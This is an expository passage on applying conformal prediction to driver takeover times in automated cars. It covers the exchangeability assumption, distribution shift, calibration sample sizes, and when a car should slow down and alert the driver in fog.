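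*Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence* (2024) applies conformal prediction to the times when human drivers reach a merging point. It states the method's main condition, that the data must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. If ice makes drivers hesitate, takeovers in January are not exchangeable with takeovers in July.

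An unfamiliar kind of road can make a model's safety margin much less reliable. Suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.42 seconds, the earlier estimate for a single driver. A margin of about 2.3 seconds would then cover 95 percent of cases. If drivers on the unfamiliar road take one second longer than predicted on average, about 17 percent will exceed the margin instead of 5 percent. Some newer methods adjust the margin as errors come in, but their guarantees hold only in the long run and don't cover the first snowfall.

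Even without a shift, the 95 percent is an average. It could be 99 percent on empty roads and 80 percent in dense traffic. It also varies with which cases happen to be in the calibration sample. With 99 cases, the true figure will usually lie between about 91 and 98 percent. A bound that fails only once in 1,000 takeovers needs at least 999 calibration cases.

Those cases must be individual takeovers, not averages like the ones that Ayoub and colleagues used. Nine takeovers from each of 11 people would also be inadequate, because one driver's takeovers resemble each other more than they resemble a new driver's.

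### A cautious default

When a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, or the upper bound on the time a handover needs exceeds the time available, the simplest response is to leave control where it is. This is no longer cautious when the automation itself is failing. In thickening fog, a car that postpones the takeover until its model reaches high confidence may be driving with cameras that no longer detect the vehicle ahead. The car could instead slow down and alert the driver at the first signs of fog, while the cameras still work, though some of these warnings would be unnecessary.
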